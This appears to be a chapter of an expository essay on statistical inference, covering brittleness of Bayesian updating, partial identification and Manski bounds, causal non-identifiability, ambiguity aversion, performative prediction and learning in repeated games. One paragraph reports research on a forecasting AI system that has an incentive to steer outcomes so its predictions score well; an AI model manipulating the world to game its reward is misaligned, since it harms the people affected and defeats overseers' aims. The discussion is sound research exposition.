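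Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, explain the result with an example. Their model contains a family of smooth densities on the numbers between 0 and 1, each with a different mean θ, and the prior for θ is uniform. The data, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, give an estimate of 0.26 for θ. Wallstrom and Higdon then cut every density with θ below 0.99 to zero in a tiny interval around each data point. The altered densities stay very close to the originals in total variation distance, but they make the data impossible. This rules out every θ below 0.99, so the estimate rises to nearly 1, even though the probability of four data points at or below 0.40 when θ = 0.99 is about 10<sup>−38</sup>.

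Even one notch would be enough, because a density that makes one data point impossible makes the whole record impossible, so a longer record offers no protection. Owhadi and colleagues describe their result as an extreme form of dilation. Contamination sets widen for a similar reason.

### Which changes to a model are reasonable?

Wallstrom and Higdon reply that nobody would take the notched densities seriously. A statistician may worry that a curve has slightly the wrong shape, but not that it has gaps exactly where the data are about to fall. She couldn't place the gaps before seeing the data. In their view, the problem arises because the set of permitted models is too large.

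Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a set always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out every worst-case analysis. They are right that a credal set chosen before seeing the data can contain the notched densities, since a total variation neighbourhood includes notches in every possible place. But this doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt such a neighbourhood, and Wallstrom and Higdon's point is a good reason not to.

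A likelihood cutoff does not solve the problem. It would discard the notched member, but the neighbourhood also contains members with narrow spikes at the data points, which fit finely measured data far better than the original model does. A member with spikes only where θ is above 0.99 makes the data about a hundredth as probable as one with the same spikes for every θ, so it would pass a cutoff of 0.001, and it gives an estimate of nearly 1.

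Evans objects in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews* that real measurements have finite accuracy, so continuous models only approximate a finite reality. This objection has some force, because a change of less than 0.02 in total variation distance can't remove all the probability from an interval that the model gave probability 0.02. Coarse measurements therefore rule out many notches.

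The required precision can also be absurdly high. In a related result that Owhadi and colleagues report, the agent estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single data point. She has a fixed prior for only some of its moments (the averages of the value, its square, its cube and so on). Her highest estimate is 0.5 before she sees the data point. If her prior covers only the first moment, their bound guarantees that her highest estimate exceeds 0.9 once she measures to about one part in a million. If it covers the first ten, the guarantee requires a precision of about 10<sup>−44</sup>.

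Another response is to measure changes to the model by how much they alter the logarithm of the likelihood. On this scale, a notch that reduces a density by a factor of a billion is a large change, and one that reduces it to zero is an infinite change. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that small changes in this sense have only a limited effect on the agent's conclusions, but the bound on this effect grows as the data become more informative.

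Economists often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (Libgober 2026) lets beliefs about a buyer's signals vary within a relative-entropy neighbourhood. When trade is always efficient, the disagreement raises the price but doesn't prevent any trade. This divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is tiny from a fully notched density to the original but infinite from the original to the notched density, so only a limit on the second excludes notches.

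Even sensible limits can fail if they apply to each observation separately. In another example from Owhadi and colleagues, the agent has an upper probability of 0.5 that a quantity exceeds 3/4. Every distribution she considers agrees with a reference distribution about the probability of each data point to within a factor of γ. With very fine measurements, her upper probability after n data points approaches

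1 / (1 + γ<sup>−2n</sup>).

If γ is 1.1, the upper probability is 0.87 after ten data points and 0.9999 after fifty, because the small permitted errors multiply. If the agent instead knew the probability of the whole record to within a factor of 2, her upper probability would be 0.8 no matter how long the record was. With a factor of 1, it would stay at 0.5, but she could learn nothing from the data because every distribution would give them the same probability.

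## Quantities that no amount of observation determines

Ruth and Sam's disagreement lasted because each signal had the same probability in different states of the world. This also happens in ordinary statistics whenever the data leave out part of what the agent wants to know.

### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a polling firm asks a random sample of people a yes-or-no question. Of those it contacts, 20% do not answer, and 60% of the rest say yes, so 48% of the sample says yes (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). Given these answers, the share of the whole population that would say yes could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those who did not answer would say yes, to 68%, if all of them would.

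Economists call this range the identified set, meaning the values a quantity could still have when the distribution of the observable data is fully known. If the set contains more than one value, the quantity is partially identified. Francesca Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that partial identification is a different problem from having a small sample. With 100 people, chance could easily move each end of the range by 0.05. With a million, it would rarely move either end by more than 0.001, but the ends would still be 0.2 apart.

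A different kind of data helps, such as a survey with fewer missing answers. If only 5% of people did not answer, a sample of 1,000 would leave a range about 0.11 wide, including the usual 95% margins for sampling error. That is narrower than the range left by a sample of a million with 20% of answers missing.

Charles Manski began the modern study of such problems in 1989. In one of his examples, researchers study whether homeless people have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. If the researchers assume that the people they lost are like the people they found, they get a single number, as the same assumption gives exactly 0.6 in the survey. But the assumption is about the missing people, so the data can't refute it.

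How much the agent can learn also depends on which quantity she asks about. If the survey is about income and there is no upper limit on what people earn, the average income of the population could be arbitrarily high, because the silent 20% might include a few people with enormous incomes. But the median must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the reported incomes.

### The effect of a treatment

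Manski (1990) applied this reasoning to cause and effect in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. Nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it, so one of the two outcomes is always unobserved for each person.

Suppose a share p of the population receives the treatment. The outcome occurs for a share a of the treated and a share b of the untreated. If everyone received the treatment, the share with the outcome would be somewhere from

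pa to pa + (1 − p),

because we don't know how the untreated would have responded. If no one received it, the share would be somewhere from

(1 − p)b to (1 − p)b + p.

The effect of the treatment is the first share minus the second. It is smallest when the first share is at its lowest and the second at its highest, and largest in the opposite case. The range for the effect therefore has width (1 − p) + p, which is always 1.

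Manski and Daniel Nagin studied the records of 13,197 young offenders in Utah. Courts had sent 11% of them to residential facilities, and 77% of those reoffended, compared with 59% of the others. The share reoffending would have been between 0.08 and 0.97 if courts had sent everyone, and between 0.53 and 0.64 if they had sent no one. The effect of a residential sentence on reoffending is therefore between −0.55 and 0.45. Records of 13 million offenders with the same percentages would give the same range.

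The data halve the range of possible effects, which without data runs from −1 to 1. But the narrower range always includes 0, so the data alone never show whether a treatment helps or harms. With more than two treatments, the range for comparing any two is wider, because some people received neither.

### What Bayesian updating leaves alone

An agent with a precise prior gets a precise answer even here, but part of it comes from her prior and stays there. Let φ stand for the distribution of the observable data, which in the survey consists of the shares answering yes, answering no and not answering. Let θ be the true share who would say yes. After the survey, the agent's probability that θ lies in some range A is

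p(A | data) = ∫ p(A | φ) dp(φ | data).

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, point out that the data change only one of the two terms in the integral, the agent's opinion about φ, which settles on the true distribution with enough data. The data never change the other term, p(A | φ), her prior for θ given φ, because every θ compatible with φ makes the data equally probable.

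The agent's opinion about the 20% who didn't answer can still change. If she expects them to resemble the people who did, a run of yes answers will raise her estimate for both groups. But the survey can't test whether she was right to expect that.

In 1998 Dale Poirier showed that in such cases the prior's influence does not fade as the data accumulate. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the end result, in which the data determine the region of possible values and the prior determines how probability is spread within it. For example, an agent who considers every possible share of yes answers among the silent 20% equally likely ends up with a uniform distribution between 0.48 and 0.68.

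Her 95% interval is then 0.485 to 0.675, which is narrower than the identified set. Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2012 that this is typical. If all the silent people would say yes, the true share is 0.68, and her interval excludes it no matter how many people the firm contacts. Brendan Kline and Elie Tamer (2016) avoid the problem by estimating the identified set itself. An agent can properly become almost certain that the identified set runs from 0.48 to 0.68, because that is a claim about φ.

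### A credal set that ends at the identified set

Giacomini and Kitagawa replace the single prior with a credal set that combines one prior for φ with every possible prior for θ given φ. After pointwise conditioning, the lower probability that θ lies in A is the probability that the whole identified set lies inside A, and the upper probability is the probability that at least part of it does.

They prove that, as the data accumulate, the set of the members' estimates of θ converges to the identified set and shrinks no further, provided that the identified set is a bounded interval whose ends vary continuously with φ. If the identified set has gaps, the estimates fill them in.

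The table shows this for the survey. Every member initially assigns equal probability to all divisions of the population into "yes", "no" and "no answer".

| People contacted | Probability that a random person would say yes | Probability that a majority would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.31 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.10 to 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

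The range in the middle column narrows to a width of 0.2, with almost all of the narrowing in the first hundred people, while the range in the last column widens until it is vacuous. After 100 people, the agent still thinks the bottom of the identified set might be above one half, which would guarantee a majority. After 10,000, she is practically certain that one half lies inside the identified set, so whether there is a majority depends entirely on the people who did not answer.

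The usual remedies for the inertia of a vacuous prior do not work here, although the problem looks similar. Limiting the strength of the priors would not help, because the survey contains no evidence about the silent people that could change even the weakest prior. A likelihood cutoff would not help either, because all the members of the set give the data the same probability. The agent could start with a narrower set, in which the expected share of silent people who would say yes is between 40% and 80%. Her range for a random person would then end at 0.56 to 0.64. But that range is narrower only because of what she assumed, and more data will not narrow it further.

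Whether to include every conditional prior is a matter of judgement. Doing so would throw away information if the agent has good reason to think that silent people resemble the others. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting results from both a single prior and many priors, so that readers can see how much of a conclusion came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. They don't claim that everyone should use many priors.

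That part can be large. Giacomini and Kitagawa reanalysed a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Economists using this model often assume little more than the direction of certain responses. With those assumptions alone, the unrevisable prior largely determined the usual Bayesian conclusions. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) cites several other applications in which much of the apparent information came from the unrevisable prior.

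For a policymaker who must still act, *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a rule that picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all the conditional priors. Like Γ-maximin, this rule yields a decision without shrinking the credal set.

### The same data from different causes

The missing outcomes in Manski's bounds are an instance of a more general gap between observing and intervening. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half of all patients take a treatment, half of all patients recover, and treatment and recovery are statistically independent. Two causal models predict exactly these data.

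In the first model, one fair coin determines whether a patient takes the treatment and another determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, two hidden factors, each present in half of all patients, affect both treatment and recovery. Patients take the treatment if they have both factors or neither. Those with the first factor recover whether or not they are treated, and those with only the second recover only if treated. But patients with only the second factor never take the treatment, so no one observes its effect on them.

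| Treated? | Recovered? | Share of patients | Would recover if treated (first model) | Would recover if treated (second model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | No | No |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | 1/4 | No | Yes |

If everyone were treated, half of the patients would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second. Manski's bounds for this share are 1/4 and 3/4, so the second model's value matches the upper bound. An agent who is undecided between the two models will remain exactly as undecided after a billion patient records, because each record is equally probable under both.

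Observational data can also strongly suggest the wrong conclusion. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, who all survive if they take it. Patients without the resistance all die if they take the drug, but 30% of them would survive without it.

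Bareinboim and colleagues show that this problem is almost universal. They use a hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about what we observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For any causal model of the kind they study, some other model makes the same predictions about all observations but a different prediction about some intervention. They also prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost all models, even complete knowledge of the results of interventions leaves some questions of the third kind unanswered. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception.

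*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information observation leaves out. It constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description answers every observational question, however many variables there are, but the information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. Doubling the variables therefore leaves about four times as much unknown, even with infinite observational data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version of this problem for individual cases, where several models fit the same recorded history, and examines how far beyond the observations one must go to resolve their disagreement.

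*The Causal Description Gap* also applies its result to AI. Recent benchmarks have found that large language models reason unevenly about causes. The paper suggests one possible reason is that training a system to predict observations need not make it good at predicting interventions. The result concerns worst-case families of systems, so it does not show that any particular model must fail. Language models also learn from text that reports many experiments, so their training data is not purely observational, and they can learn from it what happened when someone intervened. The theorem fully applies only to questions that no one has tested by intervening and that no known mechanism answers.

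### Assumptions, instruments and experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a proof that causal inference is impossible. The theorem concerns what follows from observational data alone, and an agent who adds assumptions can often infer more. If she knows that nothing affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, she can rule out the second model above. She could also rule it out by assuming that variables that are independent in the data have no effect on each other. Researchers who infer causal structure from data often make a more careful version of this assumption. But both models fit the data, so she can't learn from the data whether either assumption is true.

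Weaker assumptions may only narrow the range of possible values. If we assume that a residential sentence never makes a young offender less likely to reoffend, the range for its effect in Utah shrinks from [−0.55, 0.45] to [0, 0.45]. If we assume instead that it never makes anyone more likely to reoffend, the range becomes [−0.55, 0]. Someone who finds both assumptions plausible and can't choose between them is left with the original range. Molinari therefore recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, so that readers can judge what they are relying on.

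An instrument is a variable that influences who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a court assigns half of its young offenders by lottery to a strict judge and half to a lenient one. The strict judge sends 80% to a facility, and 70% of those reoffend. The lenient judge sends 10%, and 80% of those reoffend. Each judge sends the rest home, and half of those reoffend.

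| | Share reoffending if all were sent | Share reoffending if none were sent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge's cases | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Lenient judge's cases | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Both together | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Because of the lottery, the two groups should respond alike on average, so each true share must lie in both judges' ranges. The effect of a residential sentence is then between 0.01 and 0.31, whereas pooling the cases without using the lottery would give −0.405 to 0.595. The data now show that the facility increases reoffending, provided that the judges differ only in whom they send there. If the strict judge also imposes longer probation, the comparison fails. Ranges that did not overlap would reveal such a problem, but it can exist even when they do.

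The limiting case is a randomised experiment in which everyone complies. Everyone in one group receives the treatment and no one in the other does, so both average outcomes can be estimated and the range for the average effect closes as the sample grows. But even this experiment can't settle whether a particular patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it. Suppose half of patients recover with the treatment and half recover without it. If the treatment does nothing, she would have died anyway. But perhaps half of patients recover only with the treatment and the other half only without it, in which case she would have lived. Both accounts predict the same results in every trial of this kind, so an agent's range of credences that she would have lived can stay at 0 to 1 after any number of them.

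### Choosing not to find out

An agent who dislikes ambiguity may also decide not to experiment. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) describes an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each round, the agent bets on black or yellow and learns only whether she won. She thinks it equally likely that the share of yellow balls is 2/3, 1/3 or 0.

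If she always bets on black, she wins a third of the time, as she expected, and learns nothing about the yellow balls. A first bet on yellow would also have a 1/3 chance of winning and might reveal a better bet, so an agent who maximised expected winnings and cared about the future would try it. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent bets on black forever, even if two thirds of the balls are yellow and she could have doubled her winnings.

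Battigalli and colleagues describe a "certainty trap", in which an agent's choice is the best one given her beliefs and its results never contradict them. They prove that if only one option is ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse agent stops experimenting at least as early as an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same beliefs, and is no more likely to end up with the option that is actually best. They apply this to a monopolist who knows how well a low price sells but not a high one. If the monopolist keeps charging the low price, every sale will be consistent with the view that the high price would fail.

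Battigalli and colleagues agree that an agent who dislikes ambiguity would typically pay more than others for information that removed it outright. In their model, however, she can learn only by choosing the ambiguous option, which she wants to avoid. Their agent has a single prior over the possible urns and a separate aversion to ambiguity, so her ignorance does not come from a wide credal set.

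Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns*, reach a similar conclusion with a credal set. Their agent can bet on a colour from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from a second urn in which the share of red is either 1/2 + α or 1/2 − α. Her probability that the second urn is mostly red has a range centred on 1/2. Before betting, she can watch a signal of the second urn's composition, with noise of standard deviation σ, for as long as she likes at a cost of c per unit of time. A winning bet pays 1. She plans ahead using a version of Γ-maximin.

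Epstein and Ji prove that she refuses to watch at all if the upper end of her range is at least r, where

2 ln(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r) = 2α³/(cσ²).

If α is 0.25, σ is 1 and c is 0.01, then r is about 0.68, so an agent whose range is 0.3 to 0.7 bets on the known urn straight away. An agent with a precise credence of either 0.3 or 0.7 would watch the signal instead. The imprecise agent judges the next stretch of signal by whichever credence in her set makes a revealing result least likely. When the signal has leaned towards red, that is the credence that most favours blue, and vice versa. Watching the signal therefore looks less worthwhile to her than to either precise agent.

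Unlike the agent who pays to avoid free evidence because of dilation, she declines evidence that costs something and would eventually narrow her range. A lower cost makes refusal rarer. If c were 0.001, she would refuse only if her range were at least as wide as about 0.04 to 0.96. But at any positive cost, she would refuse if her range were wide enough. Epstein and Ji mention an experiment by Trautmann and Zeckhauser in which people passed up chances to learn about an ambiguous urn at no visible cost, and suggest that even a slight mental effort could make refusing rational.

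## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent who always bets on black never learns about the yellow balls, but her bets don't change what is in the urn. A public forecast, by contrast, can change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a regulator announces the probability p that a troubled bank will fail, and let f(p) be the bank's actual chance of failing once people have heard the forecast. The forecast is self-confirming if f(p) = p.

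If gloomier forecasts make depositors steadily more nervous, f(p) might be 0.2 + 0.5p. The only self-confirming forecast is then 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Depositors might instead ignore any forecast below 0.5 and panic at anything higher, so that the chance of failure jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at p = 0.5. Then 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-confirming. Or the government might rescue the bank whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. If a rescue cuts the chance of failure from 0.9 to 0.1, no forecast is self-confirming, because every forecast below 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.9 and every other forecast leads to a chance of 0.1.

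Suppose the regulator has made forecasts about thousands of similar banks and knows f exactly. If depositors are nervous, this evidence gives her a precise forecast of 0.4. If they are panicky, she still has to choose a forecast, because either 0.1 or 0.9 would be right if she announced it. Both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so she has to choose on grounds other than accuracy, such as whether she wants the bank to survive. An onlooker who doesn't know which forecast she will announce may have an imprecise credence, from 0.1 to 0.9, that the bank will fail, but this credence will become precise as soon as she announces one.

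In the rescue case, the regulator can't announce an accurate forecast, but she can still have a precise credence. If she announces 0.7, she knows that the chance of failure is now 0.1, so she can set her credence at 0.1. The case would be more troubling if the government could read her mind and reacted to her credence instead of her announcement, because then she could never hold a correct credence.

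A wide credal set is more likely if the regulator does not know f. Suppose she always announces 0.1, and a tenth of the banks fail. That record fits the panic case, but it also fits a world in which depositors ignore her. Her range for the failure rate if she announced 0.9 could stay at 0.1 to 0.9 however many banks she observes. She could find out by announcing 0.9, but that might cause a panic. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

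### From Morgenstern to Simon

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that affected the outcome. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can influence an outcome and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied elections, where a forecast can attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). They showed that an accurate forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps.

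The proof for a single probability is short. A chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the diagonal where f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-confirming.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions seem to defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

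Continuity is a reasonable assumption if many people react to a forecast at different thresholds, because their reactions average out. It is less reasonable if an institution uses a single cutoff. In Wisconsin, for example, public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence that students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. The rescue case has the same pattern.

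The theorem also does not show that a forecaster will find the right number. Suppose the government's willingness to rescue the bank grows gradually, so that the chance of failure falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A forecast of 0.5 is now self-confirming. But a regulator who announces 0.51 will find that the chance is 0.42. If she announces 0.42 next time, the chance will be 0.9, and if she then announces 0.9, it will be 0.1.

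### Retraining on data that the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Developers often retrain their models when the data change, but the model itself may be causing the change. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

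Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit better the data that results from using it. Retraining such a model on new data returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The loss measures how badly a model fits. It curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

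For a single forecast scored by its squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, upwards or downwards. The condition is therefore that this slope is less than 1. Retraining means announcing the frequency that followed the previous forecast, as in the table.

| How people respond | Self-confirming forecasts | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous depositors | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.425, … |
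| Panic | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, … or 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, … |
| Rescue | None | 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, … |
| Gradual rescue | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … |

With nervous depositors the slope is 0.5, so the forecast's distance from 0.4 halves every time. In the panic case the forecasts also settle, but the first forecast determines where. A regulator who started at 0.8 could collect years of data that matched her forecast of 0.9, and never see that 0.1 would have been just as accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

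Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. In one example, the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, and the only stable model is 0. Retraining from any other starting point makes the model alternate between 1 and −1 forever, even if the model affects the data only very weakly.

An unstable forecast can have a smaller expected error than a stable, self-confirming one. With nervous depositors, the expected squared error of announcing p is 0.2 + 0.1p. The stable forecast of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24, while announcing 0 has an expected error of 0.20, even though the bank then has a 0.2 chance of failing. The false forecast does better because it calms depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

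*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers an AI system that is rewarded for accurate forecasts and can influence the world through them, which gives it an incentive to steer outcomes. They argue that if training ignores each forecast's effect on the outcome, it leads to self-confirming forecasts instead.

### Stability by randomising

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that finding a stable model becomes much harder once the data respond strongly enough to push εβ/γ even slightly above 1. Finding an approximately stable model is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. They consider an efficient method for this unlikely. They also prove that any method that relies on retraining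 will sometimes need exponentially many rounds.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among all the models that a no-regret algorithm produces. Such an algorithm is a learning method whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The random mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more stable with more rounds. This holds however people respond, including when f has jumps.

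In the rescue case, such an algorithm eventually announces forecasts just below 0.5 about half of the time and just above 0.5 the rest of the time. About half of the banks fail, so no fixed forecast would have fitted the record better than 0.5. Yet each announcement is far from the actual chance of failure, which is 0.9 after a forecast of 0.49 and 0.1 after a forecast of 0.51. The mixture is a stable way of making announcements, but the regulator can't adopt it as her credence about a particular bank.

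In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a related result about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a probability of 0.7 occur 70% of the time. He shows that a forecaster who randomises can always efficiently find forecasts that pass a wide range of calibration tests, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the other data she uses. His explicit guarantees are for tests that change continuously with the forecast, so they don't cover a test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 as entirely different.

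He also shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be useless. Suppose, as an extreme case, that f(p) = p, so whatever chance the forecaster announces becomes the true chance. If she announces 0.5 for everyone, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one person from another and have the largest possible expected squared error. If she announces 0 or 1, she is never wrong. Every number from 0 to 1 is self-confirming here, even though she knows f exactly.

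### Opponents who are also forecasting

In a game, the people the agent is trying to predict are also trying to predict her. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who meet repeatedly, know their own payoffs and choose the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. They proved that Bayesian players learn to predict how the game will go if each player gives positive probability to every course of play that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. This is the absolute continuity condition again, with the true probabilities in place of a second agent's. A player meets it if she gives any positive probability to her opponents' actual strategies, which Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth".

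The grain can be tiny. If a player gives a probability of one in a million to her opponent always playing heads, and the rest to her opponent choosing each move by flipping a fair coin, 30 heads in a row raise the first probability to 0.999.

As players learn, their behaviour comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. But *Belief Learning*, a survey article, points out that they learn only about the moves they actually make. Two players who always cooperate may never find out what the other would do after a betrayal. If a player's credal set includes both certainty that her opponent would forgive a betrayal and certainty that the opponent would retaliate forever, her credence in forgiveness can still range from 0 to 1 while her forecast of the next move becomes precise.

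The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Unless a player's forecast of heads is 0.5, one of her own moves is strictly better, so she plays it for certain. She switches between heads and tails as her forecast changes, so neither player plays heads with a fixed probability as the other assumed.

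Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that this is a general problem. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, strengthens the result. For a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once:

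- **Learnability:** the players learn to predict each other if both use strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity:** a player who considers a strategy possible also considers certain variations on it possible.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any strategy a player might use, her opponent has a strategy, the twin, that would make hers a bad choice, and she would discover this if she learned to predict him. If she considers the twin possible and could learn to predict it, her strategy can't be her best response. For example, if each player thinks the other remembers only the last ten rounds, the best response requires a memory of more than ten rounds. The theorem still holds if players randomise and only approximately optimise. It does not rule out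 convergence, and *Belief Learning* notes that some methods that violate consistency converge in many games.

The theorem concerns the accuracy of forecasts, not their precision. Suppose every member of a player's credal set treats her opponent as a coin of unknown bias, with a prior of limited strength. A long record in which he plays heads half the time then narrows her forecast to about 0.5, even if he is certain to play heads next. She could avoid this mistake by including every possible strategy in the set, but her prior would then be vacuous, and her probability range for heads on his next move would stay at 0 to 1.

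### Why rational players can be unpredictable

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2001) makes no assumptions about the players' priors or how they learn. In its version of matching pennies, the players win prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows how much the other likes the prizes.

Suppose both players care only about the current round and can predict each other's intentions. If one is certain to play heads, the other will predict this and respond with a definite move. But no pair of definite moves is best for both, since one player always wants to switch. At least one of them must therefore be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. If player B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, B's tastes must make the two moves equally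 good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many forecasts are possible after a given number of rounds, whereas B's tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the probability of such a match is zero. So in every round, at least one player must be making a bad prediction.

Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise among all their moves. If the payoffs vary by small random amounts, drawn once before play starts, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply, because the players' beliefs lack a grain of truth.

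As in the rescue case, accurate forecasts by both players would lead to behaviour that made the forecasts wrong. This does not mean that either player must have a wide credal set. *Belief Learning* explains that an opponent's move can be determined by his tastes and still look random to someone who doesn't know them. A forecast of 0.5 may be as reasonable here as it is for a fair coin. Foster and Young also note that the frequencies of moves can approach those of an equilibrium, so an outside observer might find the game quite regular. And the argument depends on perfect rationality, since a player who tolerated small losses could randomise without an exact balance.

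### Programs that predict each other

If players are computer programs, each could try to predict the other by running its code. But if A simulates B while B simulates A, neither ever finishes. A program could also predict its own output and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) offers a formal solution. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that programs can query to find out whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

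Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always said yes, or always said no, would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the one case where a random answer is allowed. The paper proves that some oracle handles all such questions together. Random answers at the threshold fill the gap that a jump would leave in the graph of f.

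*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses these oracles to describe a class of possible opponents that includes the best-responding Bayesian agents themselves. Each agent can then give positive probability to the other's actual strategy. This does not refute Nachbar's conclusion that beliefs both learnable and consistent must have some kind of equilibrium assumption built in. The agents all rely on the same oracle, which plausibly supplies some of the coordination that such an assumption involves.

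The solution is theoretical, but programs can approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that Bayesian players of this kind approach an approximate Nash equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. Players who don't know the rules can use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

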